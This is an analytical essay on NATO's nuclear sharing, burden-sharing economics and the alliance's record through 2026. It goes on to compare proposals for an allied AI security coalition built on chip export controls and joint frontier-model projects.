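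The American nuclear weapons in Europe today are B61 bombs, kept at air bases. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) reported that the United States was preparing to deploy a new version that American and allied aircraft would deliver. NATO (2026) describes American "control and custody" of the bombs as absolute. Some allies volunteer aircraft and trained crews, while others send conventional forces to support them in exercises. A NATO nuclear mission would need approval from the allies in the Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president. A government that supplied aircraft could also refuse to let them fly.

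Either side can stop a joint mission, but only the United States can release a bomb. It can also fire its own submarine missiles regardless of the Nuclear Planning Group's view.

The allies reached this arrangement after a more ambitious one failed. Around 1960 American officials worried that West Germany would want its own bomb if it had no say over the weapons meant to defend it. They proposed a Multilateral Force, which by 1963 had become a plan for 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. The allies would own the force jointly, and each crew would include sailors from at least three countries.

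The plan never settled who could fire the weapons. If the United States kept its veto, the Europeans would be paying for a fleet that added nothing to their independence. If it gave up the veto, other countries would gain a share in the power to start a nuclear war. Congress was unlikely to allow that, and the Soviet Union strongly opposed it in the case of Germany. France refused to take part, and Britain was unenthusiastic and offered an alternative. President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for the force at the end of 1964.

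The Nuclear Planning Group, which dates from 1966, gave allies a forum for discussing nuclear policy, plans and exercises instead of ownership of nuclear weapons. Every ally now belongs except France, which chooses not to take part and keeps its nuclear forces separate. In 2026 the group issued its first ministerial statement since 2007, and a NATO official dismissed any suggestion that the talks had touched on transferring American weapons to allies, according to UK Defence Journal's *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*.

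Nuclear sharing changed the incentives on both sides. The allies got some influence over American plans and had less reason to build their own bombs. The United States kept control and got bases, aircraft and partners who shared the political risk. Taking part also makes a country's air bases a likely target, and some allies have decided against it. Canada's forces left the nuclear mission in 1984. Greece left in 2001, when it retired its last nuclear-capable strike aircraft, according to the Oxford Research Group.

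The arrangement has a legal weakness. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids nuclear states from handing over their weapons, or control over them, to anyone. NATO considers nuclear sharing fully consistent with the treaty, whose negotiators knew about the practice. Critics reply that a German or Belgian pilot who took off with an American bomb would have control of it. During the negotiations, the United States said that no transfer would take place unless the allies decided to go to war, at which point the treaty would no longer apply. This satisfied the allies, but it means that the distinction between sharing weapons and giving them away holds only in peacetime.

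### Why a strong state might tie its own hands

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry asks why a state as powerful as the United States was in 1945 would accept arrangements like these. The winner of a great war can get its way by force for a time, but using force drains its resources, and its lead will shrink. Weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them. So the leading state joins institutions that give others a voice and are hard to leave, and in return the others accept its leadership instead of resisting it. Ikenberry calls this "strategic restraint". He thinks democracies are better at it, because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials.

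The earlier example of a defence that costs 60 a year illustrates when restraint benefits the leading state, which gains 70 a year from the defence. If the leader forces the nine small states to pay 6 each, it comes out 64 ahead each year. If they pay 4 each, it comes out 46 ahead. Suppose the harsh terms last ten years, until the leader weakens and the others stop paying. The leader then funds the defence alone and comes out only 10 ahead each year. If the milder terms would last indefinitely, the two policies have each earned the leader a total of 690 after fifteen years, and restraint is better from then on. A government that looks fifteen years ahead has no reason to prefer either policy, and one that looks no further than the next election would choose the harsh terms.

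Ikenberry's leader is therefore far-sighted rather than self-sacrificing. Nuclear sharing fits his account well, since the Nuclear Planning Group gave allies a say in nuclear planning without giving them control of American weapons. He also points out that NATO outlived the Soviet Union, which is hard to explain if fear of Moscow was the only reason for the alliance. But the allies had few alternatives during the Cold War, so they might have accepted American leadership on worse terms. After 1991, keeping an existing institution took little effort, and the countries nearest Russia still feared it.

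### Where an ally can overrule the United States

If the United States really bound itself, there should be matters in NATO on which it cannot get its way. The power to stop the alliance from doing what the United States wants is different from the power to make the United States act against its wishes.

| Mechanism | Can one ally block what the United States wants? | Can the allies make the United States act against its will? |
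|---|---|---|
| Article 3, own capacity | No | No |
| Article 4, consultation | No, though it can withhold agreement afterwards | They can make it discuss a threat, but not agree to anything |
| Article 5, mutual defence | It can block a joint response and limit its own help | No, each ally judges what action is necessary |
| Council decisions | Yes | No |
| Integrated command | It can withhold its own forces | No |
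| Defence planning | Yes, except on its own targets | They can set it a target over its objection, but not make it comply |
| Technical standards | It can decline to adopt them | No |
| Common funding | Yes | No, the United States can also block a budget |
| Nuclear sharing | It can refuse to fly the mission | No |

Allies can block a proposal even when the United States accepts it, and they did so in December 2026. Poland had proposed shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine before they reached NATO airspace. The American Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said he saw no reason for disagreement over a limited version in which Poland would do the shooting by itself. NATO's Secretary General, Mark Rutte, then said there was "no consensus" even on that, according to Jauns.lv's *NATO austrumu flanga valstu centieni panākt izlēmīgāku rīcību pret Krieviju*, citing Politico. This was a mild test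 of the allies' power to block, because Rubio was tolerating the idea more than pushing it.

Defence planning is the clearest exception in the right-hand column. Under consensus minus one, the other thirty-one allies could in principle give the United States a target it did not want. The United States, like any other ally, could then ignore the target.

Whether this counts against Ikenberry depends on what "binding" means. His argument requires institutions that give Washington something to lose if it acts alone or walks away, not allies who can give it orders. NATO does this through shared bases, joint plans and decades of habit. But these restrain a government only if it values what it would lose. NATO's rules would do little to restrain a president who saw the bases as a burden.

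### No council that can fine its members

In the dark street example, a town council had the authority to fine Bob or Sally for refusing to pay. NATO has no equivalent. Its treaty creates no court, sets no penalties, and has no clause for suspending or expelling a member. Slovenia expects to spend 1.61% of its national income on defence in 2026, below a target that the allies set in 2014, and the other members can only complain. Under Article 13, as reproduced by The History Place, any country may leave one year after giving notice.

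The most serious test came in 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle withdrew French forces from the integrated command and told the allies to remove their troops and headquarters from France. France stayed in the alliance, so it kept its seat on the council and the protection of Article 5. The United States objected but had no legal means of stopping de Gaulle. The allies moved the headquarters to Belgium, and France stayed outside the integrated command until 2009.

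## NATO's record: deterrence, burden sharing and the risk of withdrawal

An alliance that cannot fine its members may still deter outside attacks, as its members intended. No Soviet or Russian army has invaded a NATO member since 1949, while Russia did invade Georgia and Ukraine, which had no defence pact with the United States. But Sweden and Finland stayed outside NATO throughout the Cold War, and nobody invaded them either. We cannot tell from one alliance's history what would have happened without it, so political scientists compare many pacts over two centuries.

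### Do defence pacts deter attack?

Leeds (2003) argued in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?* that alliances influence a government considering an attack by changing its expectations about who else will fight, and that the effect depends on what the allies have promised. Using records from 1816 to 1944, Leeds found that countries were less likely to start a dispute with a state whose allies had promised to defend it. They were more likely to start one if they had an ally pledged to join the attack, or if outsiders had promised to stay neutral. Studies that treat all alliances alike can miss both effects, because they partly cancel out. The data end five years before NATO was founded.

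Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) reports a result from later work by Leeds and several co-authors, which used data up to 2000. A state whose alliance requires close military coordination in peacetime is 23% less likely to become the target of a militarised dispute than one whose alliance requires little. Such disputes include threats and shows of force as well as wars. NATO is one of the close alliances because it has an integrated command and joint plans. The 23% compares close alliances with loose ones, so it doesn't measure how much safer a country is in NATO than with no alliance.

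Countries don't get their allies at random, which is a problem for all these comparisons. Countries that fear attack look for protection. In a hypothetical example, a pact reduces every country's yearly risk of attack by 30%.

| | Risk without a pact | Risk with a pact |
|---|---|---|
| Country in a dangerous region | 10% | 7% |
| Country in a quiet region | 1% | 0.7% |

Suppose that 80% of countries with pacts are in dangerous regions, compared with 20% of countries without pacts. The average risk is then about 5.7% with a pact and 2.8% without. A researcher who ignored region would wrongly conclude that pacts double the risk.

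The error can also go in the other direction and make pacts look more effective than they are. A great power may refuse to protect a country that it expects to have to fight for, as NATO's members have so far refused to admit Ukraine. The countries with pacts are then the ones that were safer to begin with.

Researchers try to correct for this by comparing countries in similar danger, but they cannot measure everything that makes a government look for allies. Some studies find that certain kinds of pacts between a small state and a great power prevent attacks while other kinds do not. Others find no deterrent effect after accounting for the danger that produced the pact. NATO has a strong protector and close coordination, the features that do best in these studies. It is reasonable to believe that NATO has deterred attacks, but nobody can say how many.

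### Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis

If NATO deters attack, every ally benefits however little it pays. By the 1960s many Americans thought their country was paying too much, and some attributed this to American moral superiority, which would be an example of leadership above national interest. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) first looked for an explanation in which every ally acts only in its own interest.

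In their model, each ally buys defence until one more unit would be worth less to it than the unit costs. Let v₁ be what one more unit is worth to the first ally, v₂ what it is worth to the second, and so on, and let c be its cost. An ally that buys any defence, say the first, stops at

v₁ = c,

but the *n* allies together would do best to continue until

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = c.

The alliance therefore ends up with less defence than its members want, as in Varian's model when efforts add up.

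Olson and Zeckhauser illustrate the model with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Suppose each unit of defence costs 9 and protects both countries, whichever one buys it. Big Atlantis has twice as much to protect, so it values each unit twice as highly.

| Unit of defence | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to Big Atlantis | 24 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
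| Worth to Little Atlantis | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Worth to both together | 36 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Alone, Big Atlantis would buy four units and Little Atlantis two. In an alliance, Big Atlantis still buys four and Little Atlantis buys none, so Big Atlantis pays the whole bill for two-thirds of the benefit. A fifth unit would cost 9 and be worth 12 to the two countries together, but neither will buy it because it would be worth only 8 to Big Atlantis and 4 to Little Atlantis.

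Olson's remedy is to split the cost in proportion to the benefit. The allies would then buy the fifth unit, with Big Atlantis paying 6 and Little Atlantis 3. But Little Atlantis would not agree to split the cost of the first four units this way, because it would have to pay 12 for protection it already gets free. Allies should therefore find it easier to share the cost of something new than to redistribute the cost of what they already have.

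In practice, allies seldom cut their forces to nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser explain that free protection works like a rise in income, and that a country will spend part of that rise on more defence. In a total war, it may spend all of it on defence. Britain did not reduce its war effort between 1941 and 1944, even though American mobilisation kept strengthening its side.

### The figures for 1964

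The model predicts that bigger allies will spend a larger share of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser tested this on fourteen members in 1964, leaving out Iceland. The United States, by far the largest, spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Britain 7.0%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg, the smallest, 1.7%. The rank correlation between size and defence share was 0.49, on a scale where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Chance alone would produce a figure that high less than one time in twenty. Differences in income per person did not explain the correlation.

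The sample has only fourteen countries, and the result depends on which ones it includes. Portugal was the second smallest but spent 7.7%, because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Leaving out Portugal raises the correlation to about 0.73, while leaving out the United States lowers it to about 0.36, too low to pass the same test. The American budget also paid for forces in Asia, which had little to do with defending Europe.

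A second test is more persuasive because it covers a case where the model predicts a different result. The allies split the cost of NATO's pipelines and depots by fixed percentages, so no ally had to pay the full price of an improvement. Smaller allies tended to pay more of these costs in proportion to their income, with a correlation of −0.54. In 1960 the United States accounted for about 74% of the allies' military budgets but 37% of these shared costs. Part of the reason, as Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge, is that the pipelines and depots were in continental Europe and became the property of the host countries.

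They concluded that the United States was a provider but was not making a sacrifice, because its large contribution was "solidly grounded" in American national interest. The other allies' small contributions were likewise grounded in their own national interests, so lecturing small allies about fairness would do little except cause quarrels.

### Protection for one country only

Portugal's soldiers in Angola served Portugal rather than the alliance. Economists, including Todd Sandler, later added such national benefits to the theory of burden sharing. In their version, a country's defence budget buys some deterrence that every ally shares and some benefits that only that country receives, such as control of a colony or a well-guarded border. The larger these national benefits, the less reason a country has to leave the spending to others.

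The balance between the two parts depends on how an alliance plans to fight. The University of Warwick's lecture slides *Burden sharing* note that NATO in the 1960s protected its members by threatening to answer a Soviet attack with massive nuclear retaliation. That threat covered Norway and Italy equally. In 1967 NATO adopted a strategy that relied more on ordinary troops, and a division guarding Norway cannot guard Italy at the same time. Studies of the following decades found a weaker link between an ally's size and its military burden.

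By 2025 the old pattern had partly reversed. Poland, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Denmark and Norway all spent a larger share of national income than the United States, which spent 3.19%, according to the German broadcaster DW. Estonia plans to spend 5.11% in 2026. If it gained only from shared deterrence, it would have almost no reason to spend anything, because its army adds so little to America's. It must be buying something that American forces elsewhere do not supply, such as troops already on Estonian soil when an attack begins.

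Greece will spend 3.65% of GDP on defence in 2026, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine is probably not the reason, because Greece was the only ally whose spending did not outpace inflation between 2022 and 2025. Its long quarrel with Türkiye, a fellow ally, is a likelier explanation. Olson and Zeckhauser had noted the paradox that suspicion between allies can make their combined forces larger.

The United States still pays more than its share, but by less than it did.

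| | American share of members' combined income | American share of their defence spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 60% | 71% |
| 2026 (estimate) | 52% | 57% |

The allies that Americans accused of free-riding in 1964 were spending about 5.6% of their combined income on defence, whereas the European allies and Canada will spend 2.5% in 2026. Both percentages come from adding up the members' figures for each year.

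### From 2% to 5%

NATO's defence ministers agreed in 2006 on a guideline of spending 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence. National leaders adopted it at the Wales summit in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. They also agreed to spend at least a fifth of their defence budgets on major equipment and research. Three allies met the 2% guideline in 2014, and only seven did in 2022.

At The Hague in June 2025, the allies promised to spend 5% of GDP on defence and security by 2035, though Spain negotiated an exemption. At least 3.5% is for "core defence", which covers armed forces and NATO's capability targets. Up to 1.5% is for broader purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks or strengthening the defence industry. Each government must submit a yearly plan showing a credible path to the core figure, and the allies will review the whole commitment in 2029 (NATO,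 2026).

The second part is easier to meet, because governments already pay for many of these things. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) projects that seventeen allies will reach 1.5% in 2026 and only five will reach 3.5%: Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece. The biggest European economies are well below 3.5%, with Germany at 2.69%, Britain at 2.56%, France at 2.22% and Italy at 2.1%, according to Mediafax's *Estimări NATO* (2026).

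Defense spending by the European allies and Canada has still grown substantially, from 1.4% of their combined GDP in 2014 to 2.3% in 2025. Their share of all NATO spending is expected to reach 42.7% in 2026, up from 30.3% in 2021, and ICDS calculates that they could outspend the United States by the end of the decade if the trend continues. But growth is slowing. Their spending rose by nearly 20% after inflation in 2025, and NATO's estimates imply a rise of about 11% in 2026.

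Official announcements can make these figures look better than they are. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) gives the increase in 2025 as more than $139 billion, but it was a little over $90 billion in constant prices and exchange rates. NATO's March 2026 report showed every ally meeting the 2% target in 2025, but revised figures later put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below it.

### What moved the money

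Reuters' *All NATO members hit old spending target, only three meet new goal* (2025) attributes the increase in defense spending to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and President Trump's demands. The timing of the increase helps to separate these two causes. *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the European allies and Canada raised their spending by 33% after inflation between 2014 and 2022, and by 54% between 2022 and 2025.

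| Period | Average yearly rise | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2022 | about 4% | Crimea, the 2% pledge and Trump's first term |
| 2022–2024 | about 13% | Full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
| 2025 | nearly 20% | Trump's return and the 5% pledge |

Trump also threatened to abandon allies during his first term, when their defense spending grew slowly. The growth rate more than tripled after Russia invaded Ukraine, under President Joe Biden, who made no such threats. This is strong evidence that Russia was the main cause of the increase. Trump may have contributed to the further acceleration in 2025, but many governments had settled their 2025 budgets before he returned to office, and weapons ordered after the invasion were starting to arrive.

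Geography also suggests that Russia mattered more than American pressure. The United States demanded much the same of every ally, yet Poland and the Baltic states, which border Russia, spend about twice as large a share of GDP on defense as Italy or France.

American pressure is easiest to see among the members that lag on spending. Czechia and Albania were set to spend less than 2% of GDP for another year, but the United States and others pressed them before the Ankara summit, and both raised their budgets just enough to reach 2%. Albania learned that it might lose the right to host the next summit, according to Metro's *NAVO* (2026). This is one of Olson's selective incentives, though the sums involved were small.

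Trump demanded the 5% figure, and without him the allies would probably have chosen a lower one. Its effect will be easier to judge in the 2030s, when governments far from Russia have to find the money, and Spain has already refused to spend that much.

The threat of American withdrawal is harder to assess, because it works only on allies that fear a third party. In the Atlantis example, if Big Atlantis leaves, Little Atlantis goes from spending nothing on defence to spending 18 on two units, but total protection falls from four units to two. European defence budgets might therefore rise while the alliance becomes weaker.

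### Suez, and the French departure

NATO's leading state has fallen out with its allies before. In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal, which a mainly British and French company had run. Britain and France made a secret plan with Israel, which attacked Egypt on 29 October. Britain and France then sent in forces on the pretext of separating the combatants.

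President Eisenhower was furious. The United States called for a ceasefire at the United Nations. When investors began to sell the pound, Washington refused to help Britain get an emergency loan until the British government agreed to withdraw its troops. Britain stopped fighting on 6 November, and the last British and French soldiers left before Christmas.

Eisenhower upheld a rule against aggression at the expense of two close allies, and in that sense he looked beyond his alliance's interests. He was also serving American interests, since he did not want to drive the Arab states towards Moscow while Soviet tanks were crushing an uprising in Hungary. He used financial power that had nothing to do with NATO, which could not restrain him. But he never suggested that the United States would stop defending Britain and France against the Soviet Union.

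Britain and France drew opposite lessons. British governments resolved to stay close to Washington, while French leaders became more determined to build their own nuclear weapon, which France first tested in 1960. Charles de Gaulle, who became president in 1959, doubted that any American president would risk New York to save Paris. In 1966 he took France out of NATO's integrated military command.

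De Gaulle could withdraw France from NATO's integrated military command in 1966 at little risk. The Soviet army would have had to fight its way through West Germany, and the American troops stationed there, before it reached France. Olson and Zeckhauser happened to observe the same year that a country sheltered behind an ally is hard to exclude from the alliance's protection, so it may have a reason to leave the formal organisation and keep the benefit. French and NATO commanders soon quietly planned how to fight side by side if war came.

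NATO recovered from the French departure within a couple of years, but this is poor evidence that it could survive an American one. France could leave without losing much because the United States stayed.

### Greenland, Iran and "NATO 3.0"

In the disputes of 2025 and 2026, unlike those of 1956 and 1966, the United States, NATO's leading state, has itself questioned the bargain. The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* notes that Trump has hinted at leaving the alliance.

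Trump has also demanded control of Greenland, where the United States already has a base. Greenland is a territory of Denmark, a founding member, and NATO has no way to respond to a threat from one of its own members. If Denmark asked for a joint response to an American threat, the United States could withhold its agreement, and the allies could not act as NATO.

The quarrel over Iran closely resembles Suez with the roles reversed. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, and European allies gave less help than Trump wanted. He called them "cowards", according to Fine Day Radio's *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe's and Canada's defence spending*, and wrote that NATO without the United States was "A PAPER TIGER". Al-Monitor's *NATO sees sharp increase in Europe and Canada's defence spending* (2026) quotes another post, in which he complained that the allies had done "absolutely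 nothing". The allies had not broken the treaty, which obliges them to help an ally attacked in Europe or North America, not one that starts a war in the Middle East. But Trump judged them by the help they gave rather than by their treaty obligations, and his view matters because he decides what the United States will do if an ally asks for help.

The third dispute concerns the division of labour. Under a plan that American officials call "NATO 3.0", described in a commentary on the legal website Mondaq, European allies would take over the conventional defence of their continent. The United States would pay less but would continue to provide the nuclear umbrella and scarce capabilities such as satellite intelligence, and would still determine NATO's overall strategy.

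There is a good case for the first half of this plan, since rich countries can afford to defend themselves and the United States has other commitments in Asia. Allies have objected more to how Washington is making the change than to the change itself. It announced troop cuts in Germany and Poland without warning, then reversed the Polish cut. It also withdrew some forces it had set aside for NATO operations. In June 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, began a six-month review of American forces and bases in Europe. He also said that America's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether other countries met their spending targets. If he meant the common budget, the threat is minor and the review of forces matters much more, because the American share of that budget is 14.9%, or about €0.7 billion a year.

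### The Ankara summit

Many allies wanted a dull summit when they met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, Gisclon (2026) reports in *Assessing Ankara*, a commentary for the Istanbul Policy Center. On paper, they got most of what they wanted.

- The declaration calls the commitment to Article 5 "ironclad" and says that European allies and Canada are assuming greater responsibility for NATO's defence.
- The allies announced more than $50 billion of new procurement.
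- They pledged €70 billion in military aid and training for Ukraine in 2026, and at least as much in 2027.
- They will invest over $40 billion in defences against drones over five years, according to NATO (2026).

Several contracts to make or maintain American-designed missiles in Europe give the United States a commercial reason to support European rearmament, which is a private benefit in Olson and Zeckhauser's sense. Türkiye, the host, also benefited, because Washington promised to lift sanctions it had imposed over Türkiye's purchase of a Russian air-defence system.

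In public, Trump repeated that the United States should control Greenland, criticised Britain, France, Germany and Italy over Iran, and hinted at cutting off trade with Spain. The allies also disagreed with Washington over access to American AI models. Janes' *Ankara summit underscores NATO unity as defence spending risks persist* (2026) lists the same disputes. Trump was reportedly much friendlier in private. Gisclon judged the Ankara summit a resounding success, "at least for now", and considered it an achievement that the alliance was still intact at the end.

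No war has yet tested the declaration. But governments that had called their commitment ironclad hesitated to request consultations only four months later, when Russian missiles fell in Poland.

### Depending on one state

A US law enacted in December 2023 bars the president from withdrawing the country from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. But a president could abandon an ally without leaving the alliance. He could bring troops home, or respond to an attack with only a statement of concern and still claim to comply with Article 5.

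Deterrence depends on how likely an attacker thinks the United States is to fight. Suppose Russia would gain 10 from seizing a piece of allied territory if the Americans stayed out, and lose 40 if they came in. It would break even if it put the chance of American help at 20%, so it would be deterred at either 60% or 30%. Deterrence can therefore survive a great deal of doubt, and outside observers wouldn't notice it weakening until the perceived chance fell below the break-even point. If better European defences cut the possible gain from 10 to 4, that point would drop to about 9%. European rearmament therefore reduces the alliance's dependence on American reliability but doesn't end it.

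Olson and Zeckhauser did not take American threats to withdraw very seriously, because the Soviet Union might conquer the undefended allies and become stronger, and the United States could not then reverse its decision. The threat is more credible from a president who sees less value in defending Europe. Such a president has more bargaining power over his allies than his predecessors had, but threats that frighten the Europeans into spending more also give Russia some reason to doubt that he would fight for them.

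Most Europeans see no alternative to NATO at present, according to Mondaq, and cannot replace American intelligence and nuclear forces. A government can double its defence budget in a few years, but acquiring satellites and developing experienced commanders takes much longer. Britain and France also have far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States.

NATO managed its members' national incentives but did not overcome them. Members underspent on defense when they felt safe and spent more when they felt threatened by Russia, which is largely consistent with self-interest. NATO's achievement was to make cooperation easier, through common plans made in advance and a shared forum for disputes, so that members could respond to danger together. This record supports the third premise if leadership means far-sighted self-interest. The United States carried more than its share of the burden for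 over seventy years and built an institution around doing so.

NATO could not guarantee that the United States would remain committed, because that decision stayed with American voters and the presidents they elected. Every ally that had relied on American protection instead of building its own forces was exposed when those voters changed their minds. Estonia and Poland, which had never felt entirely safe, were better prepared than most.

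## Proposals for an alliance on AI security

People designing an AI alliance could include in its founding terms some protection against the United States changing its mind. Most have focused instead on what the United States would share and ask for in return.

### Chips as the reward for joining

Training a frontier model takes a vast number of advanced chips, and only a few companies can make them. The American company NVIDIA designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that TSMC needs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that many steps in this chain have only one to three suppliers, while the nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The governments that host the chip companies can therefore offer chips to countries that accept their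 conditions and withhold them from the rest.

Amodei bases his proposed coalition of democracies on this power. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny both to adversaries. They would adopt compatible rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that a company could satisfy every member's rules with the same tests. Their police and intelligence agencies would jointly track terrorists who try to build weapons with AI. Members would also ensure that the group produced enough AI-driven cyberdefences and drones for mutual defence. Each would have to renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.

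Amodei first sketched the bargain in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he called it an "entente". Democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported them. The June 2026 version adds the common rules on risk and the safeguards that members must adopt. In the United States, he wants independent tests of the largest models and wants the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. If the coalition adopted similar rules, the United States would have to restrain its own companies, including his own, Anthropic, as well as share its chips. Anthropic would also benefit, because denying chips to China handicaps its Chinese competitors.

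Amodei doesn't describe a council, a voting rule or a procedure for dealing with a member that breaks its promises. The only penalty he implies is losing the benefits of membership. That might restrain a small country, but the other members could hardly expel the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. He looks to American law to address abuses by the American government, and suggests, for example, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons inside the country.

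The most immediate obstacles are the democracies' disagreements about China and their incomplete trust in Washington. Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, list three barriers to closer cooperation: unpredictable American policy, European countries' positions on China, and Washington's limited willingness to accommodate European interests. They see better prospects for cooperation on older types of chip, where the two sides' interests are closer. Amodei proposes starting with the countries that agree most and making membership so valuable that others want to join. This might persuade a country that doubts whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, but it is less likely to persuade one that fears Washington will change the terms once that country has given up its Chinese customers.

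Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would use access to the same chips to reward good regulation instead of democracy. His plan has four institutions. Each government would first regulate large training runs at home, requiring risk assessments before training and tests before release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, would then certify each country's regulation. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips. The fourth institution is a joint project to build frontier models.

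Belfield's agreement differs from Amodei's coalition mainly in how an outsider gets in. China could not join a group of democracies without changing its government or persuading the members to relax their standards, but under Belfield's agreement it could in principle earn access to chips by proving that it regulated them properly.

Belfield also describes ways to build enforcement into the chips. A supplier could detect smuggling by sending a chip a coded request and timing the reply, which would arrive slightly late if the chip had been moved to another continent. Chips could also stop working unless they regularly received a new electronic certificate. Another method would prevent a group of chips from starting a large training run until several parties had approved it. Belfield proposes this to discourage smuggling, but if it applied to data centres in the United States, it would also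 let an ally stop the leading state from acting alone, which no NATO member can do.

All of this assumes that frontier models will keep needing huge concentrations of advanced chips. Belfield concedes that his case would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced that need, or if developers learned to spread training across many smaller sites. He replies to critics of the agreement itself that American export controls already divide the world into countries that can buy chips and countries that can't, and that his scheme would at least offer the second group a way to join the first.

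### Why a leading state would share at all

Belfield's fourth proposed institution is a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. The United States, its allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, and the leading Western companies would together pay for the largest computing clusters and train frontier models on them. He rejects the usual comparison with CERN, the European physics laboratory, because CERN's work has little military use and rivals can safely take part in it.

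Belfield prefers the Joint Strike Fighter, the programme that developed the F-35 combat aircraft. The American company Lockheed Martin leads it, and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands and Norway share the cost. Partners are divided into three tiers according to how much they pay. A partner's tier determines how much technology it receives, which contracts its companies can bid for and how soon it gets its aircraft. The American government has first access and gains the most. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

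The fighter programme also shows how a leading state can punish a partner. Türkiye had helped to pay for the aircraft and made parts for it. In 2019 the United States still expelled Türkiye from the programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, though it could not have expelled Türkiye from NATO.

Belfield compares the partnership with a purely private project and a purely American one. He judges that it would be the most legitimate, safest and most peaceful of the three, and the least likely to provoke a race or allow misuse. But it would be less secure than an American project and the hardest of the three to bring about.

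The United States might prefer to keep the technology to itself. Belfield gives it three reasons to share. The first is money, because a cluster for the training runs he expected by 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. This reason is weaker if private companies can pay, and he acknowledges that the biggest could, though only by risking the whole company.

The second reason is that the allies have resources the United States needs. He lists Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories, British and Canadian researchers, and plentiful electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia. If Washington shut the allies out, they could withhold these from an American project and start their own. He doubts they would go this far, since the East Asian allies rely on the United States to protect them from China.

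His third reason is that a joint project would look less threatening to a rival, which might otherwise fear that one leader could secretly order a surprise attack with advanced AI. In a joint project, that leader would first have to win over several governments and companies. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and they could pass some of this information to the rival.

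Belfield also sees two disadvantages. The United States would have to share benefits and consult its partners, and each additional partner would give spies more opportunities. The usual cautionary example is Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship who worked on the American atomic bomb and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield replies that the clusters would be on American soil under American guard, and that the United States already trusts close allies with its most sensitive intelligence. He also notes that several of the Soviet Union's atomic spies were Americans.

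His arguments about cost and spying can be put into one inequality. Let S be the money the allies save the United States, B the benefits it hands over to them, p the amount by which their participation raises the chance of theft, and L the loss from a theft. Sharing is worthwhile if

S > B + p × L.

In an example with invented numbers, the allies save the United States 100 and receive benefits worth 40, and a theft would cause a loss of 600. Sharing is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of theft by less than 10 percentage points. If AI is more decisive and a theft would cause a loss of 3,000, the limit drops to 2 points.

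The more powerful a government expects AI to become, the less it should be tempted by other countries' money. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. A president who believed this might conclude that he should share with nobody. But if the model could not be built without Dutch machines, refusing to share with the Netherlands would leave him with no model to protect. Belfield's second reason is therefore his strongest, but it applies only to the few allies that control something essential.

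Those allies would still have less formal power than they have in NATO. Belfield considers consensus, majority voting, and votes weighted by contribution, and finds that each could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He expects Washington to make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners. Their influence would come from the terms they negotiate before joining and from their freedom to leave.

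Allies would lose more by leaving as the project grew. In the later stages of Belfield's proposal, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else, and the partnership would absorb private developers. An ally that left at that point would lose both its investment and its best route to frontier models. The partners would still have some bargaining power. They would begin with a pilot and decide every year or two whether to pay for the next cluster, so an unhappy ally could refuse.

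### A small circle for dangerous work

If spying is the main objection to sharing, one solution is to share different things with different countries. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), whose four writers include former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, proposes three circles of cooperation.

The smallest circle would study what hostile governments could do with the most advanced models, and prepare defences. It would grow out of the partnership between the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023. Members would have to be "ready, willing, and able", so close allies would not qualify automatically, even those in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

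The second circle would be for countries that supply AI or the equipment for it. They might share the benefits of safe AI with countries that agreed to regulate it, and enforce the agreement by controlling hardware exports. Zelikow and colleagues think the idea is worth considering but take no position on it, because governments have not yet settled their own relations with the companies that control the technology. Zelikow and colleagues would welcome China to this circle if it created a safety institute. The widest circle would include everyone who wanted to take part in scientific assessments of AI's risks, such as the international report that Bengio leads.

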